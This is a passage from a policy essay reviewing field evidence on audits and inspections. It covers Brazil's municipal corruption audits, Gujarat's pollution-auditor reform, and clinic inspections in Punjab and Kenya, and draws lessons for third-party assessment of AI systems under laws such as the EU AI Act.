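CGU stopped relying on the lottery alone in 2015. CGU's *Portaria No 2.008, de 7 de agosto de 2015* (2015), an ordinance that replaced the original programme, allows it to choose municipalities by lottery or by a "vulnerability matrix", which scores them on indicators such as economic development, the sums at stake, transparency and internal control. Lotteries continued for a time, and CGU's *Portaria Nº 940, de 25 de maio de 2016* (2016) announced a draw for the new programme's third cycle. Oliveira (2021), a CGU official, writes in *Atuação anticorrupção e avaliação de políticas públicas* that the agency has alternated between the matrix, the lottery and a census. Municipal audits continue, and they covered 374 municipalities in 2025, according to CGU's management report, *Relatório de Gestão 2025*.

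Researchers can use the results of the lottery audits to predict where corruption is likely. Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2021), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy*, trained a model on 797 municipal budget categories and the results of past audits. The model combines many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no splits on budget items. On data not used in training, it classified 72 percent of cases correctly, compared with 58 percent for always answering "not corrupt". It missed 44 percent of the corrupt cases.

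The model is more useful for ranking municipalities by risk. In an average year, CGU audited 203 municipalities at random and found corruption in 95. In a simulation, auditing the 203 with the highest predicted risk found about 168 corrupt ones, and 111 targeted audits would have been enough to find 95. *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, the published article (Ash, Galletta and Giommoni, 2025), likewise reports almost twice as many detections for the same number of audits.

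That gain is large for the auditors, but it raised a corrupt municipality's yearly chance of an audit only from 3.6 percent to 6.7 percent. The simulation also covers only a single round. Once mayors learned which budget items attracted auditors, they could move the theft elsewhere, and mayors who knew their predicted risk was low might steal more. Ash and colleagues therefore recommend keeping some random audits, which would leave every mayor at some risk and supply fresh data for the model.

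Choosing municipalities by predicted risk alone would have meant auditing some parties' mayors more often than others'. When the researchers required equal audit rates across the five largest parties, 84 percent of audits still found corruption, against 86 percent without the requirement. Equal rates would protect the programme from one charge of bias, but a lottery is easier to defend. Anyone can watch a draw, whereas checking a risk score requires access to the data and the formula, and publishing the formula helps mayors evade it.

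Software can also save auditors and researchers time after an audit. *Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (2025) describes a corruption index that software builds from the text of the 2003–2011 reports and that was checked against manual readings. Neither method adds penalties, so a better list of suspects raises p but leaves s unchanged.

### Who acts on the reports

CGU could not punish a municipality either. According to Ferrali and Kim, CGU passed its findings to the federal ministry responsible for the money, which could withhold funds until the municipality corrected the fault. Arrests and convictions required the Federal Police, prosecutors and judges. CGU worked with the police and prosecutors in joint operations. Oliveira counts 199 of these between 2003 and 2015 and 218 in the following four years.

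Avis and colleagues found that the increase in legal action came almost entirely from municipalities with a judiciary district, which have a court nearby. In those municipalities, an audit raised the chance of a crackdown or conviction by 35 percent, while elsewhere the effect was close to zero. The paper cites work by Litschig and Zamboni that found less corruption in municipalities where the state judiciary was present, but it does not show that corruption fell more where there was a court.

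Under an AI mandate, an inspector's report should go to prosecutors and courts outside the network that chose the supplier. If only the ministry that bought the system can act on a failed safety test, the supplier's patron can stop the case there. Brazil's mayors did not control the Federal Police or the federal prosecutors. A national ministry has no level of government above it, so the prosecutors would have to be independent of the national government, as Albania intended its special prosecutors to be.

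## Gujarat, India: pollution auditors paid by the plants they inspect

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private firms that measured their pollution, whereas Brazil's auditors drew federal salaries and did not depend on the mayors they inspected. An experiment in Gujarat measured how often the firms reported truthfully to the regulator, which is the term d in the enforcement condition.

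### How plants bought their audits

Gujarat has about 5 percent of India's people, 19 percent of its registered manufacturing output and its two most polluted industrial clusters. The state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, is responsible for about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court concluded that the Board's inspections were failing and ordered a second check. Every plant with a high potential to pollute had to hire a certified auditor each year (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the Board.

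The court foresaw the conflict of interest and added safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the Board could strike off an auditor who filed a false report. A plant that filed no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. But the plant still picked the auditor and negotiated the price.

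By 2009 the Board, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. The Board gave the reports little more than a formal review. Industry then sued in the High Court to have the scheme scrapped because the Board was not following up the reports, but lost. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the area, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors must have skipped at least some measurements.

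### What the second measurements found

Duflo and colleagues worked with the Board on an experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed audit system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. Towards the end of the second year, engineering colleges remeasured the same pollutants at the same points in a sample of plants from both groups. Auditors under the old system did not know about these back-checks in advance.

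The results were clearest for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit, but the back-checks found that 59 percent did. The auditors also reported that 73 percent of plants were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the back-checks found only 19 percent.

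The true readings did not bunch just under the limit as the auditors' readings did. They would have if plants had spent just enough on cleaning equipment to pass, or if industry had persuaded the government to set a limit that most plants could just meet, which would be regulatory capture. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, so some false reports hid no violation. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors wrote down a figure just under the limit because it took less work than measuring and documenting a very low one.

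Across all pollutants, about 44 percent of the back-check readings exceeded the limit, while the auditors reported that about 16 percent did. That puts d at roughly a third overall and at about 0.12 for particulates. With a d of 0.12, the supplier in the earlier example would face an expected penalty of 96,000, less than half of what it saves by cheating, even if an auditor visited every supplier and s stayed at 0.8.

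### The reform, step by step

The reform first took the choice of auditor away from the plants, so a plant could no longer dismiss an auditor in the hope of a better report. The research team invited all the certified private audit firms to take part, and more applied than it needed. It assigned firms to plants by lottery, in proportion to the number of audit teams each firm had.

The second change was to pay auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, regardless of what they reported, from a central pool that the researchers had raised for the study. The fee covered the cost of an average audit and left a small profit.

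Third, engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew how likely a back-check was but not which plants the colleges would visit. In the first year, the scheme set no penalty for inaccuracy, although an auditor might have feared losing its certificate or its place in the scheme.

In the second year, the team linked pay to accuracy. For each pollutant, it subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-check readings to put all pollutants on one scale. It then averaged the scores. An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks scored zero, and a positive score meant the auditor had reported more pollution than the colleges found. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the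 least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depended on the others. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the extra money from the higher fee or return some of it to the plant. Auditors known for leniency would still win customers if there were back-checks but no lottery. If plants could bargain over the price, they could push it below the cost of taking the samples.

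### More honest reports

Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a pollutant within its limit. The reform cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. By the same rough arithmetic as before, d rose from about a third to more than 0.8. Some misreporting continued. Auditors under the new system reported 39 percent of particulate readings just under the limit, while the back-checks found 14 percent in that range.

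Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. When the researchers compared each firm with itself, they found that it reported a pollutant within the limit 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new system. Each firm was certified in the same way under both systems, so better auditors joining the new system cannot fully explain why reports were more honest when the plant was not the auditor's customer.

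The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus began a year after the rest, which gives some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus started. But the lottery did not assign the timing, so something else that changed at the start of that year could explain the jump. There is also tentative evidence on back-checks. After the colleges had visited one of an audit firm's plants under the old system, the firm's later reports on plants in that system became more accurate.

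In both groups, about three in ten plants filed no audit report in a given year, despite severe penalties on paper. The results suggest that the dirtiest plants were especially likely to file nothing under the old system. Making auditors honest does not help with plants that avoid the audit.

### Which plants cut pollution

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution directly, including at plants that had filed no report. Pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as 28 percent. Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution, though J-PAL describes it as a fall in both air and water pollution. The difference in air pollution was small and could easily be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system raise the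 overall estimate. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they give reasons to think the readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The improvement came from roughly the dirtiest fifth of plants, which polluted less but often stayed above the limit. This fits how the Board punished violations. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the Board threatened closure or ordered a power cut in fewer than 10 percent of cases, compared with over 70 percent for readings more than ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report because its s was close to zero.

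Honest reports therefore reduced pollution only where the regulator was already willing to punish. The Board had cut off utilities at about 10 percent of the plants in the year before the experiment, which made it fairly active by the standards of the other cases. The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

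### Why extra inspections did little

While the audit reform was under way, the same four economists worked with the regulator to test a simpler idea: sending more government inspectors. The experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), doubled the inspection rate for plants chosen by lottery and required that the extra visits be assigned at random. Compliance increased only slightly.

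They attribute this to the extra visits going to the wrong plants. When the Board chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirty. Half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. The extra visits were assigned at random and found fewer extreme violators. Since the Board kept its harshest penalties for extreme violators, an extra visit to an ordinary plant raised p where s was low, which added little to the expected penalty.

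The researchers then built a model of a regulator that uses whatever signs of pollution it has to decide where to inspect. In their simulations, inspections the regulator targeted cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so better measurement would cut emissions further.

This agrees with the simulation from Brazil, where choosing municipalities by predicted risk uncovered far more corruption than a lottery did. But the model assumes that the regulator wants to reduce pollution as much as it can. An official in a patronage network could use the same freedom to visit rivals ten times a year and never visit friends. An AI inspectorate that lets its staff choose which systems to visit would therefore need some random visits too, as Ash and colleagues recommended for Brazil. The lottery in the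 audit reform decided who inspected each plant rather than which plants to inspect, and little is lost by taking the choice of inspector away from officials.

### Did the reform last?

Gujarat adopted most of the reform. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, by the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which funded the study, the Board's leadership approved the changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015 that cited the findings. The scheme provided for random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecking by academic auditors. 3ie's summary of the scheme does not include the accuracy bonus. J-PAL says that software introduced across the state in March 2015 assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulator can choose who audits which plant. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price.

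3ie credits this partly to unusual local conditions. The courts were already supervising pollution control, citizens were campaigning, and even the plants and auditors agreed that the old system had failed. A regulator whose friends were profiting from false certificates would have had less reason to invite the researchers.

Random assignment of auditors seems to have survived. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) reproduces an order to allot auditors for 2020–21 "through randomization". ATIRA's *Environmental Audit*, an undated guide by a Gujarat textile research body that also works as an auditor, says the Board assigns ATIRA's clients and sets its charges. The number of clients an auditor gets depends partly on its quality and integrity, which could partly make up for the missing bonus.

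The quality of the reports is more doubtful. In 2022 the national audit office examined reports from 2017 to 2019 on 26 units, including power stations and refineries, which are generally larger than the plants in the experiment. CAG of India's *Other important issues*, a chapter of the office's review of air pollution control in Gujarat, found that only six of the reports calculated the total amount of pollution emitted, and five of those did so incorrectly. The auditors' chimney readings also differed from the Board's inspection reports and from the plants' automatic monitors. Honest readings taken on different days can differ, so this does not prove that auditors were inventing figures again. But the Board had not asked the auditors about the missing data, and it did not publish the reports, so outsiders could not check them.

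The Board was also losing staff. The CAG of India found that the state government abolished 223 of the Board's 728 posts in February 2018. Between 2008 and 2020 the number of permits the Board had granted rose about three and a half times, while the number of samples it analysed under its main pollution laws rose by only a quarter. The Board had 304 staff against 866 sanctioned posts, according to its annual report for 2024–25, cited in the Secretariat's *Acute Manpower Crunch Cripples Pollution Control In Gujarat*. The lottery protects an auditor from pressure by the plant, but the Board still needs people to read the reports and act on them. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the effects might fade, for example if the colleges doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

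India has since extended outside audits to the whole country, with weaker protection against the conflict of interest seen in Gujarat. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that under the Environment Audit Rules of 2025 either a state board or a plant may hire a registered auditor, the plant for its own compliance. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that projects will be assigned at random and that auditors may not have financial or family ties to them. Random assignment would offer little protection if a plant could also hire its own auditor and use that report to satisfy the regulator. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, so the government could still adopt Gujarat's fixed price.

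### Who picks the assessor under AI rules

Kazakhstan's AI law seems to let the owner of a system hire its auditor, and richer jurisdictions have made similar choices. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not require most suppliers of high-risk systems to use an outside assessor. A company that sells software to rank job applicants or decide who qualifies for welfare benefits checks its own product against the Act's requirements and signs a declaration.

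Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the main exception. Their suppliers need a certificate from a notified body, an assessment organisation approved by a member state, unless they fully follow official European technical standards. AI built into products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing assessment, which often involves a notified body too.

A supplier that needs a notified body may choose any of them and pays its fee. The Act forbids notified bodies to help design or sell the systems they assess, and national authorities supervise them. Gujarat's High Court had imposed comparable safeguards on auditors before 2009. The Act allows authorities to re-examine a certified system but does not require anyone to retest a random sample, which is how the Gujarat reform exposed false readings. For biometric systems meant for the police or immigration authorities,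 a public authority takes the notified body's place. That removes the commercial motive, but the certificate's reliability then depends on the authority's independence.

The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The proposal would not have changed who selects or pays the notified body.

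New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The auditor must not have a stake in the employer or the vendor, but one of them normally hires and pays it. The law sets no pass mark, so an auditor has less reason to falsify results than in Gujarat, although an employer may still fear a lawsuit if it publishes results that suggest bias.

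Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool influences decisions enough to be covered, and some may have commissioned audits and kept them private. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, so an employer that ignores the law runs little risk.

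The city did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The colleges' back-checks in Gujarat likewise found violations that the original audits had missed.

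The hope of being hired again was enough to produce the Gujarat results without politicians putting pressure on auditors. A mandate that lets the supplier hire its auditor therefore encourages false certificates even without political patronage.

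## Pakistan and Kenya: government inspections of clinics

A government inspector earns the same salary whatever the report says, and so lacks the commercial motive that led Gujarat's private auditors to write false readings. But politicians can put pressure on inspectors and their superiors. Two randomised experiments, one in Punjab, Pakistan, and one in three Kenyan counties, tested the effect of inspecting health clinics more often and making the inspections harder to fake. Clinics in Kenya improved. In Punjab, inspections rose for a time but doctors' attendance did not clearly rise, and the researchers found unusually direct evidence that politicians were protecting absent doctors.

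### Punjab gives its inspectors smartphones

Punjab has more than 100 million people and 2,496 rural government clinics, called Basic Health Units, which provide vaccinations, antenatal care and simple treatment. Each should have a doctor on duty from 8am to 2pm, six days a week. When surveyors visited unannounced in November 2011, they found a doctor at only 24 percent of clinics. Empty posts explain only part of this. In the experiment's comparison districts, 53 percent of clinics had a doctor on their books, and surveyors found those doctors at work on 42 percent of visits. Doctors can also earn money in private clinics, often from patients they first met in the public ones.

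Each inspector was responsible for about 21 clinics and had to visit every one once a month, noting on a paper form which staff were present. Before the experiment, only 23 percent of clinics had received their monthly visit. An inspector could demand an explanation from an absent doctor, and the senior health official of the district could suspend doctors on contract, stop their pay or transfer them to a less desirable place. But the senior official could do little about a lazy inspector beyond issuing a reprimand or asking the province for an investigation, which was slow.

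The provincial health department and a team of economists replaced the paper form with a phone app, in a programme called "Monitoring the Monitors". Callen, Gulzar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Data and Policy Decisions* that the app recorded the time and place of each inspection. The inspector also had to appear in a photograph with every member of staff marked present. Reports went straight to an online dashboard for senior health officials, who could now see which inspectors were visiting their clinics.

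Eighteen of 35 districts, chosen by lottery, got the system, while the other 17 kept the paper forms. Surveyors returned to a sample of 850 clinics in June and October 2012, again without warning. The sample covered 240 of the 297 constituencies that elect Punjab's provincial assembly, so the researchers could see whether the reform worked differently under different politicians.

### A rise in inspections that faded

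*The Political Economy of Public Sector Absence* (Callen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2016), an early draft, reported that the system raised inspections by 76 percent. *Data and Policy Decisions* (Gulzar, Callen and colleagues, 2019) put the rise at 74 percent and also reported a "suggestive" 57 percent increase in doctors' attendance. The 2020 paper replaces these figures and is less favourable.

In June 2012, 51.9 percent of clinics in districts with the app had been inspected in the previous month, compared with 25.5 percent elsewhere. By October, a year after the programme began, the figures were 33.8 and 23.5 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant under the usual tests. Averaged over both rounds, the increase is still 74 percent, so the single figure in the drafts did not show the decline.

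The effect on doctors is harder to interpret because the lottery happened to assign the app to districts where attendance was already 17 percentage points higher. The researchers found no effect when they compared the change over time in the two groups (the estimate was minus one point), but a 10-point increase when they adjusted for each clinic's attendance at the start. The result is weak evidence because it depends so much on the method, and Callen and colleagues treat it that way. Midwives, dispensers and other staff did not attend more often under either method.

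### Why a politician would protect a doctor

*The Political Economy of Public Sector Absence* (Callen, Gulzar and colleagues, latest manuscript 2022, published 2023), a companion paper by the same team, describes several reasons for a politician to look after a doctor. Clinic staff often belong to powerful families that can bring in votes. The election commission also recruits them to help draw up voter lists and oversee polling, so a friendly staff member can ignore fraud. Even a doctor who does nothing in return is useful, because arranging a good posting shows voters that the politician has influence over the state.

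The researchers did not observe these exchanges. But they found that incumbents were more likely to win re-election in 2013 where more doctors had said in 2011 that they knew their politician, even after allowing for how competitive the previous election had been.

They then interviewed 34 of the province's 36 senior district health officials and all 116 inspectors in post. Forty percent said that in the previous two years a powerful person had pressed them or a colleague to leave a badly performing employee alone or to give someone a preferred posting. Thirty-two percent named a member of the provincial assembly as the source. Officials may exaggerate interference to excuse their own inaction, but inspectors who scored higher on a personality test for conscientiousness reported more of it, as one would expect if they were the ones trying to punish absence.

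About a quarter of the doctors said they knew their assembly member personally. Within the same constituency, these doctors were 17.7 percentage points less likely to be at work when surveyors arrived. Doctors without such a connection were present on 46 percent of visits. The lottery did not assign these connections, though, so doctors who had them may differ in other ways, such as having a more profitable private practice.

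### Measuring political competition

Callen and colleagues measured competition by squaring each candidate's share of the 2008 vote and adding the results. A higher number means less competition, since four candidates with a quarter of the vote each give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, while two with half each give 0.50. The measure is rough, because a tie between two candidates falls into the least competitive third of constituencies.

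Constituency borders cut across health administration borders, so the researchers could compare clinics within five kilometres of a constituency border, where much the same officials were in charge but the politicians differed. Doctors' attendance was 18 to 20 percentage points lower on the less competitive side. This gap does not appear in the simple averages. In districts without the app, surveyors found a doctor on 24 percent of visits in the least competitive third and 20 percent in the most competitive. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the border comparison, and a similar one within counties, correctly removes other differences between places. The comparison is sensible, but relying on it makes this result less secure than the interviews and the figures on connected doctors.

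### Red flags for absent staff

The dashboard also let the researchers test whether senior officials acted on bad news. It marked an inspection report in red if three or more of the clinic's roughly seven staff were absent. Nobody outside the research team knew this rule. Clinics with two staff absent are much like clinics with three absent, so any later difference between them probably comes from the red mark.

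Surveyors who visited 11 to 25 days after the inspection found a doctor at 41.3 percent of the flagged clinics and 23.6 percent of the others, a difference of 17.7 points. (The introduction to the 2022 manuscript gives 27 points, but its results section and the 2020 paper both give 17.7.) There was no such difference between clinics with one absence and clinics with two, neither of which the dashboard flagged. Government officials told the researchers that the likely cause was the senior official reprimanding the doctor. The comparison uses only 130 inspection reports, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

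The politics of the constituency made a large difference to both the app and the red flag.

| Change in doctors' attendance, in percentage points | Most competitive third | Middle third | Least competitive third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone system | +10.2 | −5.9 | −6.6 |
| Red flag on the dashboard | +35.9 | +0.4 | −8.7 |

Only the 35.9 is clearly different from zero by itself, and the 10.2 narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. But in both rows, the gap between the most and least competitive constituencies is hard to explain by chance. Within the competitive constituencies, the app raised attendance only among doctors who did not know their politician, by 26.6 points. The red flag followed the same pattern, but the figures split by whether doctors knew their politician come from only 91 reports.

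Callen and colleagues suggest one way the app could have reduced attendance. Because inspectors now needed a photograph of the staff, they may have begun telling doctors when they were coming, which would have let the doctors safely stay away on other days.

The app raised p, the chance of an inspection in the enforcement condition, and the red flag made it more likely that a finding reached someone with power to act on it. Neither could do much to raise s, the chance of punishment, where a politician protected the doctor from the official. Politicians also objected to a proposal to open the dashboard to the public, which would have let voters see which clinics had no doctor. The province did extend the system to all its districts after the experiment, and it was still running in 2020.

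### Kenya writes one checklist for every clinic

Kenya's problem was unsafe clinics more than absent doctors. Nine professional boards and councils regulated different parts of health care, and together inspected about 4 percent of facilities a year, all of them private. A national survey in 2012 found that 2 percent of facilities met minimum standards for patient safety. The World Bank's *Driving Revolutionary Ideas into Practice* reports that 3 percent did in the three counties that later took part in the experiment. More than half of the private facilities there had no valid licence.

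From 2013 the Ministry of Health, the boards and a World Bank team designed a new system and tested it in a project called the Kenya Patient Safety Impact Evaluation. Bedoya, Das and Dolinger (2022), in *Randomized Regulation*, describe the checklist at its centre, which has 471 items in 14 sections and applies to public as well as private facilities. The items cover such matters as water, lighting, sterile supplies and waste disposal. Some require inspectors to look behind the paperwork. The legal form, KMPDC's *The Public Health Checklist Forms Rules 2016* (2016), asks whether the inspection team has verified the registration numbers of 5 to 10 percent of the staff. (KMPDC is the Kenya Medical Practitioners and Dentists Council, which licenses most facilities.)

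The inspector entered the answers on a tablet, which calculated a score as a percentage of the maximum, and that score determined what happened next.

| Score | Category | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less, or no valid licence | Non-compliant | Immediate closure |
| 11–40% | Minimally compliant | New inspection in 3 months; closure if the score is not above 40% by the third inspection |
| 41–60% | Partially compliant | New inspection in 6 months; closure if the score is not above 60% by the third inspection |
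| 61–75% | Substantially compliant | New inspection in 12 months |
| Above 75% | Fully compliant | New inspection in 24 months |

The boards insisted on keeping these demanding thresholds even though pilot inspections had shown that nearly every facility would fall in the 11–40 percent band.

### The experiment in three counties

The government tried the system in Kakamega, Kilifi and Meru counties from November 2016 to December 2017. Bedoya and colleagues counted all 1,348 health facilities there, including unlicensed ones, and grouped them into 273 local markets, each no more than four kilometres in radius. The lottery assigned whole markets because patients of a closed clinic go to its neighbours, which would have made comparisons between neighbouring clinics misleading. In 90 markets, every facility was due for inspection. In another 96, inspectors also posted a letter grade from A to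 D on the wall. The remaining 87 kept the old system, with almost no inspections in practice.

The researchers' own surveyors measured the results with the same checklist three to eight months after the inspections ended. The surveyors were independent of the inspectors, as the engineers on Indonesia's village roads had been.

The average score was 35.5 percent in the comparison markets and 5.2 points (15 percent) higher in the inspected ones. Private facilities gained 6.3 points and public ones 2.8. The average facility improved without any grant or loan, but remained far below the 60 percent that the rules eventually required. Posting the grades made no difference, perhaps because few patients noticed them.

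The rule did not measurably raise what the average patient paid. Charges per visit rose by 24 percent at the average facility, but the rise was concentrated in small private clinics with few patients. When facilities are weighted by their number of patients, the increase was 4 percent and could easily be due to chance. Total use of clinics did not fall. Public facilities saw 19 percent more outpatients, about eight more a day, while private ones saw slightly fewer. The mix of richer and poorer patients stayed the same, although critics of minimum standards often expect the poor to lose access when cheap clinics close.

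Bedoya and colleagues checked whether clinics had gamed the list. Completing all the cheapest items, such as printing instructions and pinning them up, would have added 34 points to the average score. But clinics improved more on infrastructure, equipment and mid-priced supplies than on written procedures. Their scores also did not bunch just above the 40 percent threshold, unlike the false readings in Gujarat, which bunched just under the pollution limit.

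The checklist measures what a clinic has, not how its staff treat patients. The surveyors watched 19,178 contacts between staff and patients and found no clear improvement in infection control. At the start, staff cleaned their hands on 2 percent of the occasions that called for it. The researchers had no usable data on infections or deaths, so the evidence that patients became healthier is indirect.

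### Closures that came late or did not last

Enforcement was much weaker than the rules suggested. All unlicensed facilities were liable to closure, but the government closed only 45 percent of unlicensed private facilities, along with 7 percent of licensed ones. Closures took an average of 70 days from the inspector's recommendation, although the protocol allowed one day. Many clinics then reopened, mostly without getting a licence. By the end, private facilities that had been unlicensed at the start were 8.9 percentage points more likely to have shut than similar ones in the comparison markets, but new unlicensed clinics had replaced them.

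*What Lies Behind Successful Regulation?* (Tama, Khayoni and colleagues, 2021), a separate study based on interviews with 77 people involved in the pilot, from clinic staff to ministry officials, explains some of the delay. The original plan was for the county's public health officers to carry out closures, but they largely failed to do so. Some said it was not their job or that they had no money for transport. Others lived in the same village as the owner and feared what would happen after the national team went home. Some county officers owned clinics themselves. A World Bank field worker reported hearing from clinic staff that one officer collected money from them every month.

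The ministry in Nairobi responded by sending its own coordinator to close facilities, which caused delays of up to six months. Political connections still helped owners. One inspector described a clinic that operated normally with a closure notice on its door, and thought that the owner knew "big people in the county offices". The owners therefore used much the same methods as Punjab's absent doctors, although the Kenyan evidence consists of interviews and does not show how common this was.

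About 87 percent of the gain for the average patient came from facilities that stayed open and improved, and only 5 percent from bad ones closing. Clinics that the researchers judged unlikely to face closure improved at least as much as those at high risk. Bedoya and colleagues suspect that better clinics invested to stay ahead of competing neighbours that the rules had forced to improve, but they note that the experiment was not designed to test this.

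Another possible explanation is that owners expected harsher enforcement than they got. Village officials in Olken's Indonesian study may also have overestimated their auditors. If so, the effect should shrink as owners learn how slow closures are. It had not shrunk by the end of the study, when the facilities that had spent longest in the programme had gained about 7 points and later joiners about 4. But only 6 percent of the facilities had been through all three inspections, so hardly any had yet learned what happened to a clinic that failed the last one.

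### Why Kenya did better

The countries were not randomly assigned their inspection systems, so any explanation of the difference in results is partly guesswork. Some of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. A Kenyan clinic that buys a steriliser has it for years, whereas a doctor in Punjab must decide every morning whether to go to work. Infection control was the Kenyan measure closest to daily conduct, and inspections made no clear difference to it either.

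Fixed rules probably helped. In Exemplars in Global Health's *Kenya shows how clear regulations and regular inspections improve quality*, Charles Kandie, who was head of health standards at Kenya's ministry, said the checklist took discretion away from inspectors. Clinic staff received the list in advance and watched the tablet produce the score. Inspectors could not visit the same clinic twice in a row, a form of the rotation that Tirole recommended, and World Bank staff rechecked some scores at random. Most people Tama and colleagues interviewed said bribery had been common under the old inspections and rare under the new ones, though a few reported that inspectors had asked for bribes.

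Punjab's photographs and location stamps also made reports hard to fake, so honest reporting cannot fully explain the difference between Punjab and Kenya. In Kenya, a low score put a facility in a category and set the date of its next visit. In Punjab, a senior official had to decide to make a phone call. But Kenya's rules were less successful at removing discretion over closures than over scores. A task force gave facilities with expired licences 90 days' grace, because closing them all would have left patients without care, and strikes in public hospitals made officials reluctant to close private clinics.

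The type of facility inspected also mattered. Seventy percent of the Kenyan facilities were private or charitable, and a private owner who loses a licence or a customer loses income. Punjab's doctors were public employees who were usually paid whether or not they came to work. Kenya's results fit this, since public facilities gained less than half as many points as private ones. But staff in public facilities complained to Tama and colleagues that they had no budget to fix anything, so the smaller gain may reflect a lack of money more than a lack of motive. Public clinics still improved without extra funds, which shows that inspection can work under government ownership.

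In Kenya, interviewees said the people who could protect clinics from inspectors were mostly local, so the ministry could partly get around them by closing clinics from Nairobi. In Punjab, the province ran the clinics and the politicians who interfered to protect those being inspected sat in the provincial assembly, so referring a case upwards did not take it beyond their reach. Nobody has tested whether Kenyan clinics with well-connected owners improved less, because the trial did not record owners' political ties. Kenya's approach would also be less useful for a system that the national government runs itself, such as the algorithm that sets the country's health insurance premiums.

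Outside help may have mattered most. The World Bank says that inspectors had no job description, training material or management system when its team arrived. The team helped to create all three. The government took only the 12 best candidates from the training course, and those who served worked full time on inspections. Punjab's inspectors, by contrast, fitted clinic visits around other duties and rarely won promotion. World Bank field staff planned the routes and checked that closed clinics had stayed closed. Tama and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the reform, doubt that the controls on bribery would work nationally without such oversight. Punjab relied on its ordinary staff to run a new system, and its inspection rate declined.

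The evidence is strongest for political protection, because in Punjab the same app and the same red flag led to different results under different politicians. In Kenya, the effect of the rules can't be separated from the effect of the World Bank's supervision, because every inspected clinic got both, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the country's success.

### Did Kenya keep the system?

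Kenya has continued to inspect public and private facilities under a common set of rules, but it is unclear how much of the pilot survives. The ministry planned to train inspectors in the other 44 counties. In *Interest Groups and Health Facility Regulation*, a commentary on the pilot, Sriram and Keshri (2023) warned that associations of doctors and clinic owners might organise against closures as the system spread, and that the regulator could be captured. In India, such groups had repeatedly fought a law to regulate private clinics.

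By 2025 KMPDC was leading a national inspection campaign under newer regulations, the Inspections and Licensing Rules of 2022. Capital FM's *KMPDC intensifies health facility inspections to safeguard patient safety* (2025) reports that KMPDC, working with other regulators and the counties, had closed 728 facilities and downgraded 301 since March of that year, and that 31 people had been arrested. Kenyans.co.ke's *KMPDC Shuts Down 728 Health Facilities Across Kenya in Patient Safety Crackdown* reports that inspectors had examined 1,938 facilities. That is about one in six of the 12,438 facilities that *How much does effective health facility inspection cost?* gives nationwide for 2019, and far more than the old rate of 4 percent a year.

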